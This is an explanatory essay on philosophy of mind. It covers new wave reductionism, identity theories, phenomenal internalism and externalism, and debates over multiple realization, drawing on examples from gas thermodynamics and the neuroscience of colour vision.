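# New wave reductionism and internalism about the mind

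## Reduction, identity and internalism: the basic ideas

New wave reductionism is an account of how one scientific theory reduces to another. Its defenders apply it to psychology and neuroscience, and argue that mental states can reduce to brain states even when no strict laws link the terms of the two sciences. Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle developed it between the late 1970s and the late 1990s. Internalism about the mind, by contrast, is the thesis that what goes on inside a person's head determines what that person experiences. Many philosophers who accept new wave reductionism also assume internalism, as do many who accept new wave materialism, a similarly named identity theory. But a mental state could reduce to something physical that extends beyond the head, and an experience could depend on the head alone without reducing to anything physical. Evidence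 for one thesis may therefore be irrelevant to the other.

When a person looks at a ripe tomato, light bounces off it into the eyes, signals run along the optic nerves, and patterns of firing spread through the visual cortex. The person also has an experience of the tomato as red and round. In this case, the mind-body question is how the experience relates to the firing. Pautz uses the tomato as a running example in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, and this section will use it to explain the other basic ideas too.

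The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the subject to have it. In the interview *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado 2026), the philosopher Brian McLaughlin gives the contrasting example of a rock, which doesn't feel anything when it accelerates. The content of a mental state is what it is about or represents. A visual experience of a tomato represents something red and round at a certain place, so it is accurate only if such a thing is there. A person who hallucinates a tomato may have an experience with the same phenomenal character, but its content will be false. Beliefs also have content, and a person can believe that tomatoes are fruit even while asleep.

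Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, either is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. Dualists disagree. Substance dualists such as Descartes take the mind to be an immaterial thing. Property dualists usually accept that a person is made entirely of matter, but hold that some of that person's properties, such as having the tomato experience, are not physical and do not follow from the physical ones.

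Philosophers often state the dispute in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The look of a picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels, since the picture can't change unless some pixel does. McLaughlin and Sobrado discuss a version for physicalism that Frank Jackson proposed. If physicalism is true, any possible world that copies ours in every physical respect, and contains nothing beyond what the copying requires, copies ours in every respect, including experiences of tomatoes. A property dualist holds that there could be such a copy in which the viewer's brain fires in just the same way and nobody experiences anything. This dualist may still agree that under the actual laws of nature the firing never occurs without the experience. Meeting Jackson's condition doesn't prove physicalism, because, as Jackson pointed out,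 the condition is compatible with a God who exists in every possible world.

### The identity theory

Identity theorists claim more than supervenience. On their view, the tomato experience is a brain process, much as lightning is an electric discharge. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place defended this as a reasonable scientific hypothesis when most philosophers thought logic alone could rule it out, because "experience" and "brain process" differ in meaning. Place replied that "is" has more than one use. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but someone has to look at the table to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true, even though the table and the packing case are the same object. He took "consciousness is a process in the brain" to be a claim of this second kind.

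Correlation alone would not establish such a claim. Tide levels correlate with the phases of the moon, but tides are not phases of the moon. Place argued that lightning can be identified with moving electric charges because the physics of those charges explains why an onlooker sees a flash. By the same standard, processes in the viewer's brain would have to explain why the viewer reports seeing something red and round.

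An obvious worry is that a surgeon who opened the viewer's skull would find nothing tomato-red inside. Place thought this worry rested on what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistaken idea that people who describe how things look are describing objects on a kind of inner cinema screen. Someone who reports a green after-image is saying only that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light, which can be true even if nothing in the brain is green.

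Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended a stricter version of the identity theory. He held that sensations are nothing "over and above" brain processes, and that the two are identical in the sense in which 7 is identical with the smallest prime greater than 5. His main motive was simplicity. If sensations were something extra, there would have to be basic laws of nature connecting them with arrangements of billions of neurons, and such laws would be unlike any others in physics. Herbert Feigl, another early identity theorist, had called the extra items "nomological danglers" because they would hang loose from the network of physical law.

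Much of the paper consists of objections and replies. One objection is that an illiterate peasant can describe how a tomato looks without knowing anything about brains. Smart answered that people can also talk about the Evening Star without knowing that it is the Morning Star. He was much less sure of his answer to an objection from Max Black. Even if there is only one process, we still seem to recognise it as an experience by one set of properties and as a brain process by another, and the first set may turn out to be non-physical, which would bring back property dualism. Smart replied that reports of experience are "topic-neutral". Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on which is like what goes on when they really see an orange, and this leaves open whether that something is physical.

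The two men also disagreed about what sort of theory they had. Place considered it a hypothesis to test. Smart agreed that evidence favours identifying experiences with processes in the brain rather than the heart or liver, but thought no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, the form of dualism on which brain processes cause experiences and experiences cause nothing. He compared this choice to the one raised by Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can refute Gosse's theory, but scientists reject it because it leaves too many brute facts. Looking back on Smart's paper after fifty years, Polger found in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that Smart's physicalism and his appeal to simplicity had become widely accepted, while strict identity remained a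 minority view.

The early identity theory used little neuroscience. Its stock example was that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, C-fibres later turned out to be involved in only one aspect of how the body transmits pain. The theory was also narrow in scope, since Place identified only sensations, mental images and the like with brain processes, and left believing and wanting to be analysed as dispositions to behave.

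Identity theories can be about tokens or types. The telegram "love and love and love", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, contains five word tokens, or occurrences, and two word types, or kinds of word. On a token identity theory, this particular experience of seeing a tomato, at noon today, is an event in this person's brain. On a type identity theory, that kind of experience is a kind of brain state, so any creature who has the experience is in that brain state. The token theory is much weaker. Donald Davidson accepted it while denying that any strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Many philosophers retreated to it because of multiple realization, the possibility that one kind of mental state has different physical bases in different creatures or at different times. From here on, "identity theory" without a qualifier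 means the type theory.

### Two movements with one name

Two later groups of philosophers took up this inheritance, and both acquired the label "new wave".

New wave reductionists start from how one theory reduces to another in science generally. On Ernest Nagel's older account, a theory reduces to a more basic one when its laws follow from the basic theory together with bridge laws, which are lawlike statements linking a term in one theory to a term in the other. An example is "A person has the tomato experience if and only if neural state N occurs." On Hooker's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes it, one instead combines the basic theory with limiting conditions to derive a corrected image of the old theory in the basic theory's vocabulary, then compares that image with the original. If the match is close, scientists keep the things the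 old theory described under a new description, as they kept visible light as electromagnetic radiation. If the match is poor, they drop them, as they dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning objects supposedly gave off.

So reduction in this sense need not end in identity. The Churchlands expected science to abandon beliefs and desires as it had abandoned phlogiston, a position called eliminative materialism. Bickle's *Psychoneural Reduction* (1998) recast the mind-body problem as a problem about how theories at different levels relate. Bickle later defended a blunter view, ruthless reductionism, which holds that intervening on cells or molecules and tracking the resulting behaviour already reduces mind to molecular pathways.

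New wave materialists start from a problem in the identity theory. Place and Smart had treated their identities as contingent, meaning that they might have been false. Saul Kripke then persuaded most philosophers that if A and B are one thing, there is no possible situation in which they are two. Identity theorists therefore have to explain why it seems that the tomato experience could have occurred without its brain state, or the brain state without the experience. The similar question of why it seems that water might not have been H2O is easy to answer. We pick out water by accidental features, such as filling rivers and lakes, and it takes chemistry to discover that it is H2O. But we pick out pain by how it feels, which does not look like an accidental feature of pain. Horgan and Tienson (2001), in *Deconstructing New Wave Materialism*, gave the name "new wave" to a group of materialists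 who look for the explanation in our concepts.

The central notion is the phenomenal concept, a concept of an experience that a person gets by having the experience and uses to think of it by how it feels. A colour-blind neuroscientist might know all about the brain state of someone looking at a tomato and still lack the phenomenal concept that the viewer gains by looking. On the new wave view, the phenomenal concept and the neuroscientific concept pick out the same state, but nobody could work that out by reflecting on the concepts. New wave materialists attribute the explanatory gap, the lack of any account of why a given brain process feels as it does, to this difference between concepts. Brian Loar, Christopher Hill and McLaughlin are leading proponents, and Papineau has called the general position the standard view among materialist philosophers of mind.

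*In Defense of New Wave Materialism* (McLaughlin 2001) states the identity claim in two theses. According to the Correlation Thesis, for every type of sensation there is a type of physical or functional state such that, by a law of nature, a being has a sensation of that type if and only if it is in a state of the correlated type. (A functional state is one defined by its typical causes and effects.) According to the Type Identity Thesis, each type of sensation is identical to its correlated type of state. Dualists can accept the first thesis, and so can panpsychists, who think that everything has experiences. McLaughlin defends the second by arguing that it would best explain the first.

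New wave reductionism and new wave materialism are both physicalist, but they share little else besides the label. New wave reductionists compare theories, and they can accept that an everyday notion of experience turns out to be badly wrong. New wave materialists, who compare concepts, keep experience as we ordinarily think of it and need each type of experience to be identical to a physical type.

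### Inside and outside the head

An intrinsic property is, roughly, one that a thing has independently of anything wholly distinct from it. A tomato's shape is intrinsic, but its being on a table is not. Intrinsic duplicates, such as two people who match atom for atom, share all their intrinsic properties. Phenomenal internalism is the view that phenomenal character supervenes on the subject's intrinsic properties, so that intrinsic duplicates must have the same experiences. Phenomenal externalists think that duplicates can differ in experience because their surroundings or histories differ.

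Internalism about the content of thought is a separate thesis from internalism about phenomenal character. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the stuff in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, and argued that a person there who says "water" is not thinking about water. The same point applies to the tomato if the viewer has a duplicate on a planet where the round red fruits belong to an unrelated species. When both think "that's ripe", they are thinking about different kinds of fruit, although nothing inside them differs. Many philosophers accept externalism about thoughts of this sort but still hold that the two fruits look exactly the same to the two viewers. Philosophers who believe that the phenomenal character of an experience consists in its content cannot hold both that the surroundings fix what an experience represents and that how it feels depends only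 on what is inside the head.

A view can be reductive or non-reductive whether or not it includes phenomenal internalism, as the table shows. A "reductive" view here is one on which having an experience is, by its nature, being in some physical or functional condition.

| | Phenomenal internalism | Phenomenal externalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Reductive** | Block, McLaughlin, Prinz | Dretske, Tye, Lycan |
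| **Non-reductive** | Chalmers, Horgan and Tienson, Pautz | Price and other sense-datum theorists |

For a reductive internalist, seeing a tomato as red is being in a certain brain state. Ned Block, for instance, expects phenomenal qualities to turn out to be neuroscientific properties of some kind that nobody has yet identified. Dretske, Tye and Lycan instead hold tracking theories, on which an experience represents the external property that the brain state has the function of detecting. On these theories, redness is a way the tomato's surface reflects light, and the brain state counts as an experience of red because of its link to such surfaces. Non-reductive internalists agree with Block that experience depends only on the subject's internal states, but they deny that a physical account could state what experience is.

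The last cell is the least familiar. H. H. Price thought that to have a tomato-like experience, even in a hallucination, is to be aware of a red, round, somewhat bulgy patch distinct from oneself. Pautz argues that many people are wrong to classify this view as internalist, because two intrinsic duplicates could be aware of different patches.

Some also doubt that the first cell is stable. Pautz contends that reductive internalists must explain how a brain is related to the roundness its experience represents, and that they have no physical relation to offer. New wave materialists are also not always internalists. Papineau lists Hill among those who explain the gap by appeal to concepts, but McLaughlin, in the interview with Sobrado, counts Hill with Dretske and Tye among those who take the qualities in visual experience to be properties of the environment.

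### Why neuroscience draws people towards internalism

Part of the reason is that some identity theories entail internalism. If the tomato experience is a brain state, and what makes it that state is how the neurons are arranged and firing, then anyone with an intrinsically identical brain has the same experience. New wave reductionism does not entail internalism, because Hooker's account of reduction doesn't require the basic theory to cover only what is inside the skull. The theory could also include facts about light, objects and evolution.

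Internalists also appeal to evidence. Jesse Prinz, whom Pautz quotes, argues that externalism conflicts with the science, since every measurable change in experience comes with a measurable change in the nervous system. Uriah Kriegel similarly reasons that a brain kept in a vat all its life would have the same experiences as he does if it had the same history of stimulation as his own brain.

Pautz, though an internalist, thinks this argument fails. Changes in a person's thoughts about water or tomatoes also come with changes in the brain, yet that has not persuaded philosophers that such thoughts depend on the brain alone. The correlations in vision fit both views equally well. When the viewer looks from a red tomato to a green one, the neural state changes, but so does the outside colour it normally tracks. Evidence for internalism would have to separate the two, for example by showing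 that experience follows the neural activity when the outside property would suggest a different experience. Pautz believes that neuroscience and psychophysics (the measurement of how experience varies with the stimulus) supply such evidence.

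## The history of science and the new wave model of reduction

New wave reductionists took their first evidence from the history of physics and chemistry. Physicists had explained the behaviour of gases by the motion of molecules, and visible light by electromagnetism, while chemists had abandoned phlogiston. Hooker and the Churchlands thought a good account of these cases would show what relation to look for between psychology and neuroscience, and what finding it would imply about the mind.

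### Nagel and the gas laws

New wave reductionists wanted to replace the account of reduction Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In Nagel's account, the old theory's laws follow from the basic theory and the bridge laws together. According to 2013 notes on Schaffner's *Ernest Nagel and Reduction*, Nagel's prototype was the reduction of classical thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, the theory of how molecules behave in very large numbers.

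A gas shows how the derivation goes. Suppose a 25-litre container holds one mole of gas, which is about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The old theory includes the ideal gas law:

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles, T the temperature and R a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. The right-hand side comes to about 2,490 joules, so the pressure is about 100,000 pascals, roughly atmospheric pressure.

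Mechanics offers another route to the same pressure. Picture a molecule of mass m bouncing between two opposite walls of a cubic box of side L, with speed v towards the wall. Each time it hits a wall its momentum changes by 2mv, and it gets back to that wall after 2L/v seconds. On average, then, it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. If we add up the pushes of all N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and assume that the molecules move equally in all three directions, we get:

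pV = (2/3)N × mean kinetic energy per molecule

This equation has no term for temperature. To reach the ideal gas law, Nagel needs a bridge law that equates the mean kinetic energy of a molecule with (3/2)kT, where k is R divided by the number of molecules in a mole (6.02 × 10²³), or 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K the mean kinetic energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying that by two thirds of the number of molecules in a mole gives about 2,490 joules again.

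Philosophers argued for years about whether bridge laws are definitions, brute correlations or identities. Endicott (1998) reports in *Collapse of the New Wave* that the considered opinion came to favor identities.

Paul Churchland raised a different problem in 1985. Most of the theories that scientists reduce are, strictly speaking, false. For example, one mole of carbon dioxide in a litre at 300 K exerts roughly a tenth less pressure than the ideal gas law predicts, mainly because its molecules attract one another. But if a false law follows logically from some premises, at least one of those premises is false. Churchland concluded that on Nagel's model the reducing theory would have to be false.

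Endicott points out that the falsehood could lie in one of the other premises, and the gas example shows how. The derivation assumes that molecules are points that exert no forces on one another between collisions, which is false of carbon dioxide whether or not the laws of mechanics are true. Churchland also had more extreme cases in mind, such as phlogiston, where the new theory contains nothing that a bridge law could connect to the old term. Endicott replies that Nagel's followers called these cases replacements and never counted them as reductions.

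### An image in the language of the basic theory

In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner had already proposed a model of reduction that allows for false theories. On this model, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original and make similar predictions. For carbon dioxide, the corrected version could be a gas law with extra terms for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. If this law still contains the word "temperature", deriving it will still require a bridge law.

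Churchland (in 1979) and Hooker (in 1981) removed this need by requiring scientists to build the corrected image entirely in the language of the basic theory. In the gas example, the image is the second equation, pV = (2/3)N × mean kinetic energy. It follows from mechanics and the limiting assumptions alone, without any mention of heat. Both equations contain p, but in the image it stands only for the force of molecular impacts on each unit area of wall.

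Physicists afterwards compare the image with the old law, pV = nRT, and find that the two have the same form. Replacing "mean kinetic energy multiplied by 2/(3k)" with "temperature" turns the image into the old law. Nagel used the equation between these two terms as a premise. For Churchland it is only an ordered pair of terms, and it plays "no part whatever in the deduction". It shows that the image can do whatever the old law did. If the match is good enough, physicists may then conclude that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules (up to a constant factor), so the identity is a result of the reduction rather than an assumption behind it.

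Endicott argues that the restriction on language is the only new part of the new wave model, since Schaffner already had the corrected theory and the analogy. He also thinks the restriction is a mistake, because theories at different levels develop together. His example is the cistron, the molecular biologist's counterpart of Mendel's gene. The word belongs to molecular genetics, but biologists arrived at the concept because they were looking for a structure that does what Mendel's genes do, so it is a joint product of the two theories. Endicott expects new wave reductionists to answer that a concept's origin doesn't matter as long as the basic theory can now define it, and he replies that on many accounts of meaning, history does matter. Endicott's objection seems stronger for genes than for gases. Physicists may have become interested in mean kinetic energy because of heat, but anyone who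 knows what mass and speed are can define it.

### From light to phlogiston

Churchland compared reduction to translation, which may be faithful or lame. A reduction is smooth when the limiting assumptions are not wildly false and most of the old theory's principles have close counterparts in the image of it built within the new theory. Phlogiston chemistry is at the other extreme.

| Old theory | Newer or more basic theory | Match | What happened to the old theory's objects |
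|---|---|---|---|
| Optics | Electromagnetism | Close | Visible light is electromagnetic radiation |
| Thermodynamics of gases | Statistical mechanics | Close for thin gases, worse for dense ones | Temperature stays, perhaps in revised form |
| Mendel's genetics | Molecular genetics | Loose | Genes stay, but as stretches of DNA and with many of their supposed features gone |
| Phlogiston chemistry | Oxygen chemistry | Almost none | There is no phlogiston |

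The phlogiston theorists were wrong even about the direction of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a burning object takes up oxygen, whereas they thought it gave off phlogiston.

Some cases are hard to place. Wright (2000), in *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction*, reports that new wave reductionists put temperature near the middle, because no actual gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly. But Endicott lists thermodynamics among the smooth cases if it is restricted to a suitable domain. It is hard to say who is right without some measure of how good a match is.

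In *Psychoneural Reduction* (1998), Bickle tried to make the comparison more exact. As Endicott (2001), in *Post-Structuralist Angst*, explains, Bickle stopped treating theories as sets of sentences and treated them as sets of models, meaning the things or structures that fit the theory. A model of the ideal gas law is a gas whose pressure, volume and temperature satisfy pV = nRT. A model of the kinetic theory is a swarm of particles that obeys Newton's laws. A reduction pairs gases with swarms, and Bickle required roughly three things of the pairing:

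- If a swarm that belongs to the image has a gas as its partner, that gas obeys the old law.
- Every gas for which experiments have confirmed the old law has a partner among the swarms.
- At least one case that the old theory gets wrong has a partner that the new theory gets right. Dense carbon dioxide would do.

Bickle knew that these conditions were too weak. Thermodynamics, hydrodynamics and the economics of exchange might all have the same formal structure, but nobody thinks that economics reduces to thermodynamics. He therefore added what he called ontological reductive links, which specify whether the paired items are the same thing. The items are the same for Kepler's laws and Newtonian mechanics, different for phlogiston and oxygen, and mixed for Newtonian mechanics and special relativity. So Bickle's set theory can express how well two structures match, but it can't by itself establish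 that temperature is molecular motion.

### Eliminative materialism

As eliminative materialists, the Churchlands expected the part of psychology they called folk psychology to be discarded, as phlogiston was. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. For example, we might say that a woman stayed at home this evening because she believed her grandson needed looking after and wanted to help. On their view, such explanations rest on a false theory that a future neuroscience will replace. Patricia Churchland's definition of eliminative materialism was a little looser, since it also allowed for the theory to be substantially revised rather than replaced.

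They complained that folk psychology had stagnated and gets things wrong. Wright gives the example of narcoleptics, whose falling asleep isn't caused by a belief that they are tired and a desire to rest. But few people would explain narcolepsy that way. The example shows that folk psychology doesn't cover all behaviour, which doesn't make it false.

Paul Churchland's more interesting argument came from neural networks. The activity of a network at any moment can be described by a vector, a list of numbers giving each neuron's rate of firing. The network turns one vector into another according to the strengths of the connections between neurons, and it learns by changing those strengths. In folk psychology, by contrast, beliefs have contents that a sentence can express, and one belief leads to another by something like logical inference. Churchland thought that these two accounts differed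 at least as much as the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion.

But a difference in vocabulary is weak evidence of a bad match. A list of the velocities of 6 × 10²³ molecules doesn't look like a temperature until someone takes the right average. Sentence-like structure might likewise appear in a network under the right description. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers have reconstructed syntactic trees (diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together) from the internal states of large language models, which also compute with vectors, and that these structures seem to be causally involved in the models' grammatical behaviour. Churchland's argument succeeds only if no such description fits the brain.

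Bickle made the milder prediction that psychological kinds would survive in revised form, somewhat as temperature had. He thought that the coming reductions of psychology would not be smooth enough to support identities, but that they would not be eliminations "of the caloric fluid and phlogiston variety" either. (Scientists once thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric.)

### The argument from multiple realization

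By the time the new wave appeared, most philosophers thought that Hilary Putnam had refuted reductionism about the mind in 1967. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, trace his argument to an analogy with computers. The same word processor can run on many kinds of hardware, so we can't identify a state of the program with the electrical state of any one machine. Putnam proposed that pain is likewise a functional state of the whole organism. He described it as a state of a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine whose inputs and current state fix the probabilities of what it does next. Mammals and molluscs have very different nervous systems, but both could be in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds suitably programmed computers and extraterrestrials made of green slime to the candidates.

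In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science above basic physics. Economists have laws about money, for instance, but coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common. Fodor concluded that we have many sciences because of how the world is put together, and that we would still have them if we knew all of physics.

Applied to the mind, the argument is short:

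1. Psychology reduces to neuroscience only if there are bridge laws that match each psychological kind with a single physical kind, so that wherever one occurs the other does too.
2. Because of multiple realization, there are no such laws.
3. So psychology does not reduce to neuroscience.

If a psychological kind has two physical bases, an identity theory about that kind is false. A 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* treats the case as more radical if both bases occur in the same nervous system at different times.

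Bickle accepted the second premise and rejected the first. If neuroscientists build and derive the image entirely within neuroscience, the deduction uses only one vocabulary and needs no laws connecting it to the other. He gave the same answer to Davidson, whose reasons for denying that such laws exist were unrelated to multiple realizability.

### Does the new wave collapse into the old?

Endicott thinks that this answer only moves the bridge laws elsewhere. At the smooth end of the range, new wave reductionists say that the old theory's properties are identical to properties in the basic theory. But if temperature in a gas is identical to mean kinetic energy, then it is a law that a gas has a certain temperature if and only if its molecules have the corresponding mean kinetic energy. Anyone who accepts the identity is committed to this bridge law, even though it is not among the premises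 of the deduction.

Multiple realization then causes the same problem as before. If psychology has no bridge laws, it has no identities either, and it can't be at the smooth end. According to Endicott, a new wave reductionist must, like everyone in the 1970s, either give up reduction or eliminate psychological kinds.

Bickle told Endicott in correspondence that only the deduction of the image is the reduction proper, and that identities are conclusions people draw later. This doesn't seem to help much. Without the comparison with the old theory, all that remains is a theorem of the basic theory, which isn't a reduction of anything. And if Bickle gave up his ontological links, he would face the problem about markets and heat again.

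Bickle had another reply, taken from Hooker. Even if no single type of circuit is common to all amplifiers, each particular amplifier is some particular circuit, and perhaps psychology reduces in the same way, one instance at a time. But that is the token identity theory, which opponents of reduction already accept. They add that the amplifier has two properties, being an amplifier and being a circuit of a certain type. Hooker denied that all the instances share a single property, and Bickle allowed that the functional terms may not refer to anything. Endicott thinks this amounts to eliminativism, and that it proves too much, because electrical engineers would have to give up amplifiers as well.

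Endicott's main point seems right that nobody can claim identities between psychological and neural types and also say it doesn't matter whether laws connect them. But Bickle predicted that psychology would fall short of identity, which leaves room for a weaker thesis. Neuroscientists may be able to derive close counterparts of psychological generalizations, and so explain what psychologists explained, even if psychological and neural kinds don't correspond one to one. This is of little use to identity theorists, who can't use Bickle's reply to Putnam and have to show that the multiple realization argument goes wrong somewhere else.

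### Wright's charge of hidden eliminativism

Wright thinks it is a category mistake to treat elimination as the far end of a range of reductions, and that the mistake makes eliminativism look like a natural result of reducing a theory badly. A reduction, however bumpy, refines the old theory, so we know more about something we already believed in. In an elimination, we learn that there was no such thing. Wright also expects psychology to slide toward the elimination end of the range. The basic theory alone determines what the image contains, and neuroscience keeps improving while folk psychology stays much the same, so even a moderately good match would get worse over time.

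The category mistake may be less serious than Wright suggests. Two theories can match to different degrees, whereas phlogiston either exists or doesn't, but someone can use the degree of match as evidence about existence without confusing the two. It is weak evidence, though, as one of Wright's own examples shows. Molecular biologists have kept very few of the features that Mendel gave to genes, and a gene is no longer a single unit, yet nobody says that genes don't exist. So the amount of correction a theory needs doesn't settle whether its objects exist. Bickle would need a further reason to think that beliefs are like genes, and the Churchlands would need one to think that they are like phlogiston.

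Robert McCauley, in *Reduction*, also objects to putting every case on one scale, and argues that doing so has led new wave reductionists to be too dismissive of psychology. An earlier argument by McCauley and William Wimsatt, which Endicott cites, helps to explain why. Theories replace each other when they compete to explain the same things at the same level. Phlogiston theory and oxygen theory were rival accounts of burning, so chemists had to choose between them. Thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, by contrast, are at different levels, and engineers still use thermodynamics. Psychology and neuroscience look more like the second pair, so the replacement of phlogiston theory is a poor precedent for what will happen to psychology.

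### Temperature in gases and in solids

One can defend identities without relying on the new wave model. The gas example established at most that temperature *in a gas* is mean kinetic energy. In a solid, the atoms vibrate about fixed positions, and their mean kinetic energy isn't always proportional to temperature. Because of quantum effects, the carbon atoms in a diamond at 300 K have more than twice the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas at the same temperature. The radiation inside an empty oven also has a temperature, though it contains no molecules. Temperature is therefore multiply realized, but physicists give a different account of it for each domain rather than concluding that thermodynamics is irreducible.

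David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim suggested something similar for the mind around 1970. Pain in humans could be one type of neural state and pain in octopuses another. Each identity would hold within one species and have its own bridge law, so Putnam's octopus would no longer be a counterexample.

This answer, local reduction, is closer to Nagel and Schaffner than to the new wave. As Endicott notes, we get the concept of human pain by narrowing the ordinary psychological concept of pain, so the corrected theory uses the old theory's vocabulary, which Hooker and Churchland ruled out. Endicott has also argued that Kim's version in effect eliminates pain in general, since it leaves only human pain, octopus pain and so on. If the physical basis of a mental state can change within a single person, the domain may also have to shrink to one person at one time, leaving it unclear what law remains.

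The comparison with temperature doesn't settle whether pain in general is real. Physicists have a general account of temperature that covers hot gases, hot diamonds and hot radiation. Two things have the same temperature if no net heat flows between them when they are in contact, and statistical mechanics defines temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. Neuroscientists have no such general account of pain. If somebody found one, it might be quite abstract, and a functionalist could reasonably say that it was what Putnam had in mind.

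### How much multiple realization is there?

Philosophers used to take the second premise of the argument more or less for granted. Over the last 25 years or so, some have checked it against the neuroscience.

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the premise seems obvious only because philosophers use two different standards. They count a human and an octopus as being in the same psychological state on coarse grounds, because both are in pain, but count their brain states as different on fine ones. If philosophers used a coarse standard for both kinds of state, the brain states might be the same too, and with a fine standard the pains might be different. Neuroscientists, by contrast, identify brain areas partly by comparing species and partly by what the areas do, so they can treat areas in two animals as the same despite many small differences.

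Ken Aizawa, in *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, replies that even if a psychological capacity always has the same location in the brain, the cells there could produce it in different ways. A commenter on the post objected that neuroscientists identify V1, the first visual area of the cortex, by how its cells are organized as well as by its location at the back of the head.

McGrath and Russin raise a different objection, based on artificial neural networks. If one of these networks shared a psychological capacity with humans, Bechtel and Mundale would have to count some part of it as the same "brain area" as ours. But then a brain area would be anything that does a certain job, whether it is made of silicon or living tissue, and the identity theory would become a form of functionalism. McGrath and Russin don't claim to have shown that any particular network shares a human capacity.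 A network that performs a human task may do it quite differently.

Bechtel and Mundale argue that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and that since it is plainly relevant, mental states are not multiply realized. McGrath and Russin also deny the first step of this argument. Chess is multiply realized, since people can play it with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Yet someone trying to work out the rules could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape. Similarly, studying brains can be a good way to learn about the mind even if minds could exist without brains.

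Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, set a stricter test for multiple realization than earlier writers had. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they explain that multiple realization has a "job description", which is to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. Roughly, they require two systems that psychologists put in the same kind and neuroscientists put in different kinds, where the neural difference affects how each system performs the psychological function and is more than the neural side of ordinary individual variation. They think such cases are much rarer than most philosophers suppose.

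In their 2023 paper they also attack the analogy with computers. Scientists can model thinking as computation, but that doesn't make it computation, any more than digestion is computation because it turns an input into an output. And even if mental states are computational in some sense, showing that they are multiply realized would take a further argument.

Aizawa (2022) gives the most detailed counterexample in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, which develops earlier work with Carl Gillett. The cones in the retina contain light-sensitive proteins called opsins. In the "red" opsin, the amino acid at position 180 is serine in some men and alanine in others. (Aizawa considers men because the gene is on the X chromosome, so a man has only one version.) The two proteins absorb best at slightly different wavelengths. Men with either version can pass the Ishihara test,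 in which people read numerals made of coloured dots, and vision scientists classify both groups as having normal colour vision. Aizawa concludes that normal colour vision has at least two realizations.

Strappini, Martelli and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?*, are sympathetic to multiple realization within a species and offer their own example from vision, but they doubt the opsin example. They argue that it would fail if the two groups perceived colour even slightly differently. Men with different opsins do make different matches in the Rayleigh test, a more sensitive colour-matching test. Aizawa answers that scientists still recognize a single property of normal colour vision shared by both groups. That is true, but his answer is open to Bechtel and Mundale's complaint, because the groups' vision is the same only at the coarse grain of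 the Ishihara plates, while their opsins differ at a fine grain.

Aizawa's other example avoids this problem. Once an opsin has absorbed light, it activates a protein called transducin, which passes the signal on. Transducin acts after the opsins have responded differently to different wavelengths, so a person with a variant form of it should make exactly the same colour matches as anyone else. The psychological capacity would then be the same even at a fine grain. The evidence for this example is weaker, though, because Aizawa says only that known mutations in transducin are likely to produce relevant differences among people with normal colour vision.

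If the transducin case holds up, it would show that colour vision has more than one realization at the level of proteins. Aizawa insists that claims about multiple realization always concern a particular level, and that a difference among microscopic parts doesn't imply a difference in physiology. Two people with different transducin could have the same pattern of neural activity. The example is therefore a much bigger problem for anyone who identifies a mental state with a molecular pathway, as Bickle later did, than for someone who identifies it with a type of activity in the visual cortex.

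Other recent work suggests that multiple realization is common in biology, though it often leaves the level unclear. Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, argues that it isn't scarce even by a version of Polger and Shapiro's own test. Neuroscientists call it "degeneracy" when different structures can produce the same output. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) describes how a drug that blocks one type of ion channel can affect a neural circuit's rhythm differently in different animals, because the rest of the circuit varies. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) reviews evidence that people's brains can carry out the same functions with distinct neural systems, and mentions patients who lack significant parts of the brain. If those systems differ in how they carry out the functions, they are closer to what Putnam needs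 than the opsins are.

An identity theorist can still respond to each new case by splitting the psychological kind in two, much as Kim split pain. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* (2024) argues against doing this automatically. If two types of neuron both link seeing an action with performing it, and play the same part in larger systems, there seems to be no psychological reason to distinguish two capacities. Splitting the capacity only to save the identity theory would make the theory impossible to refute. But psychologists would have their own reason to split it if they found that the two types of neuron learned at different speeds or failed in different ways.

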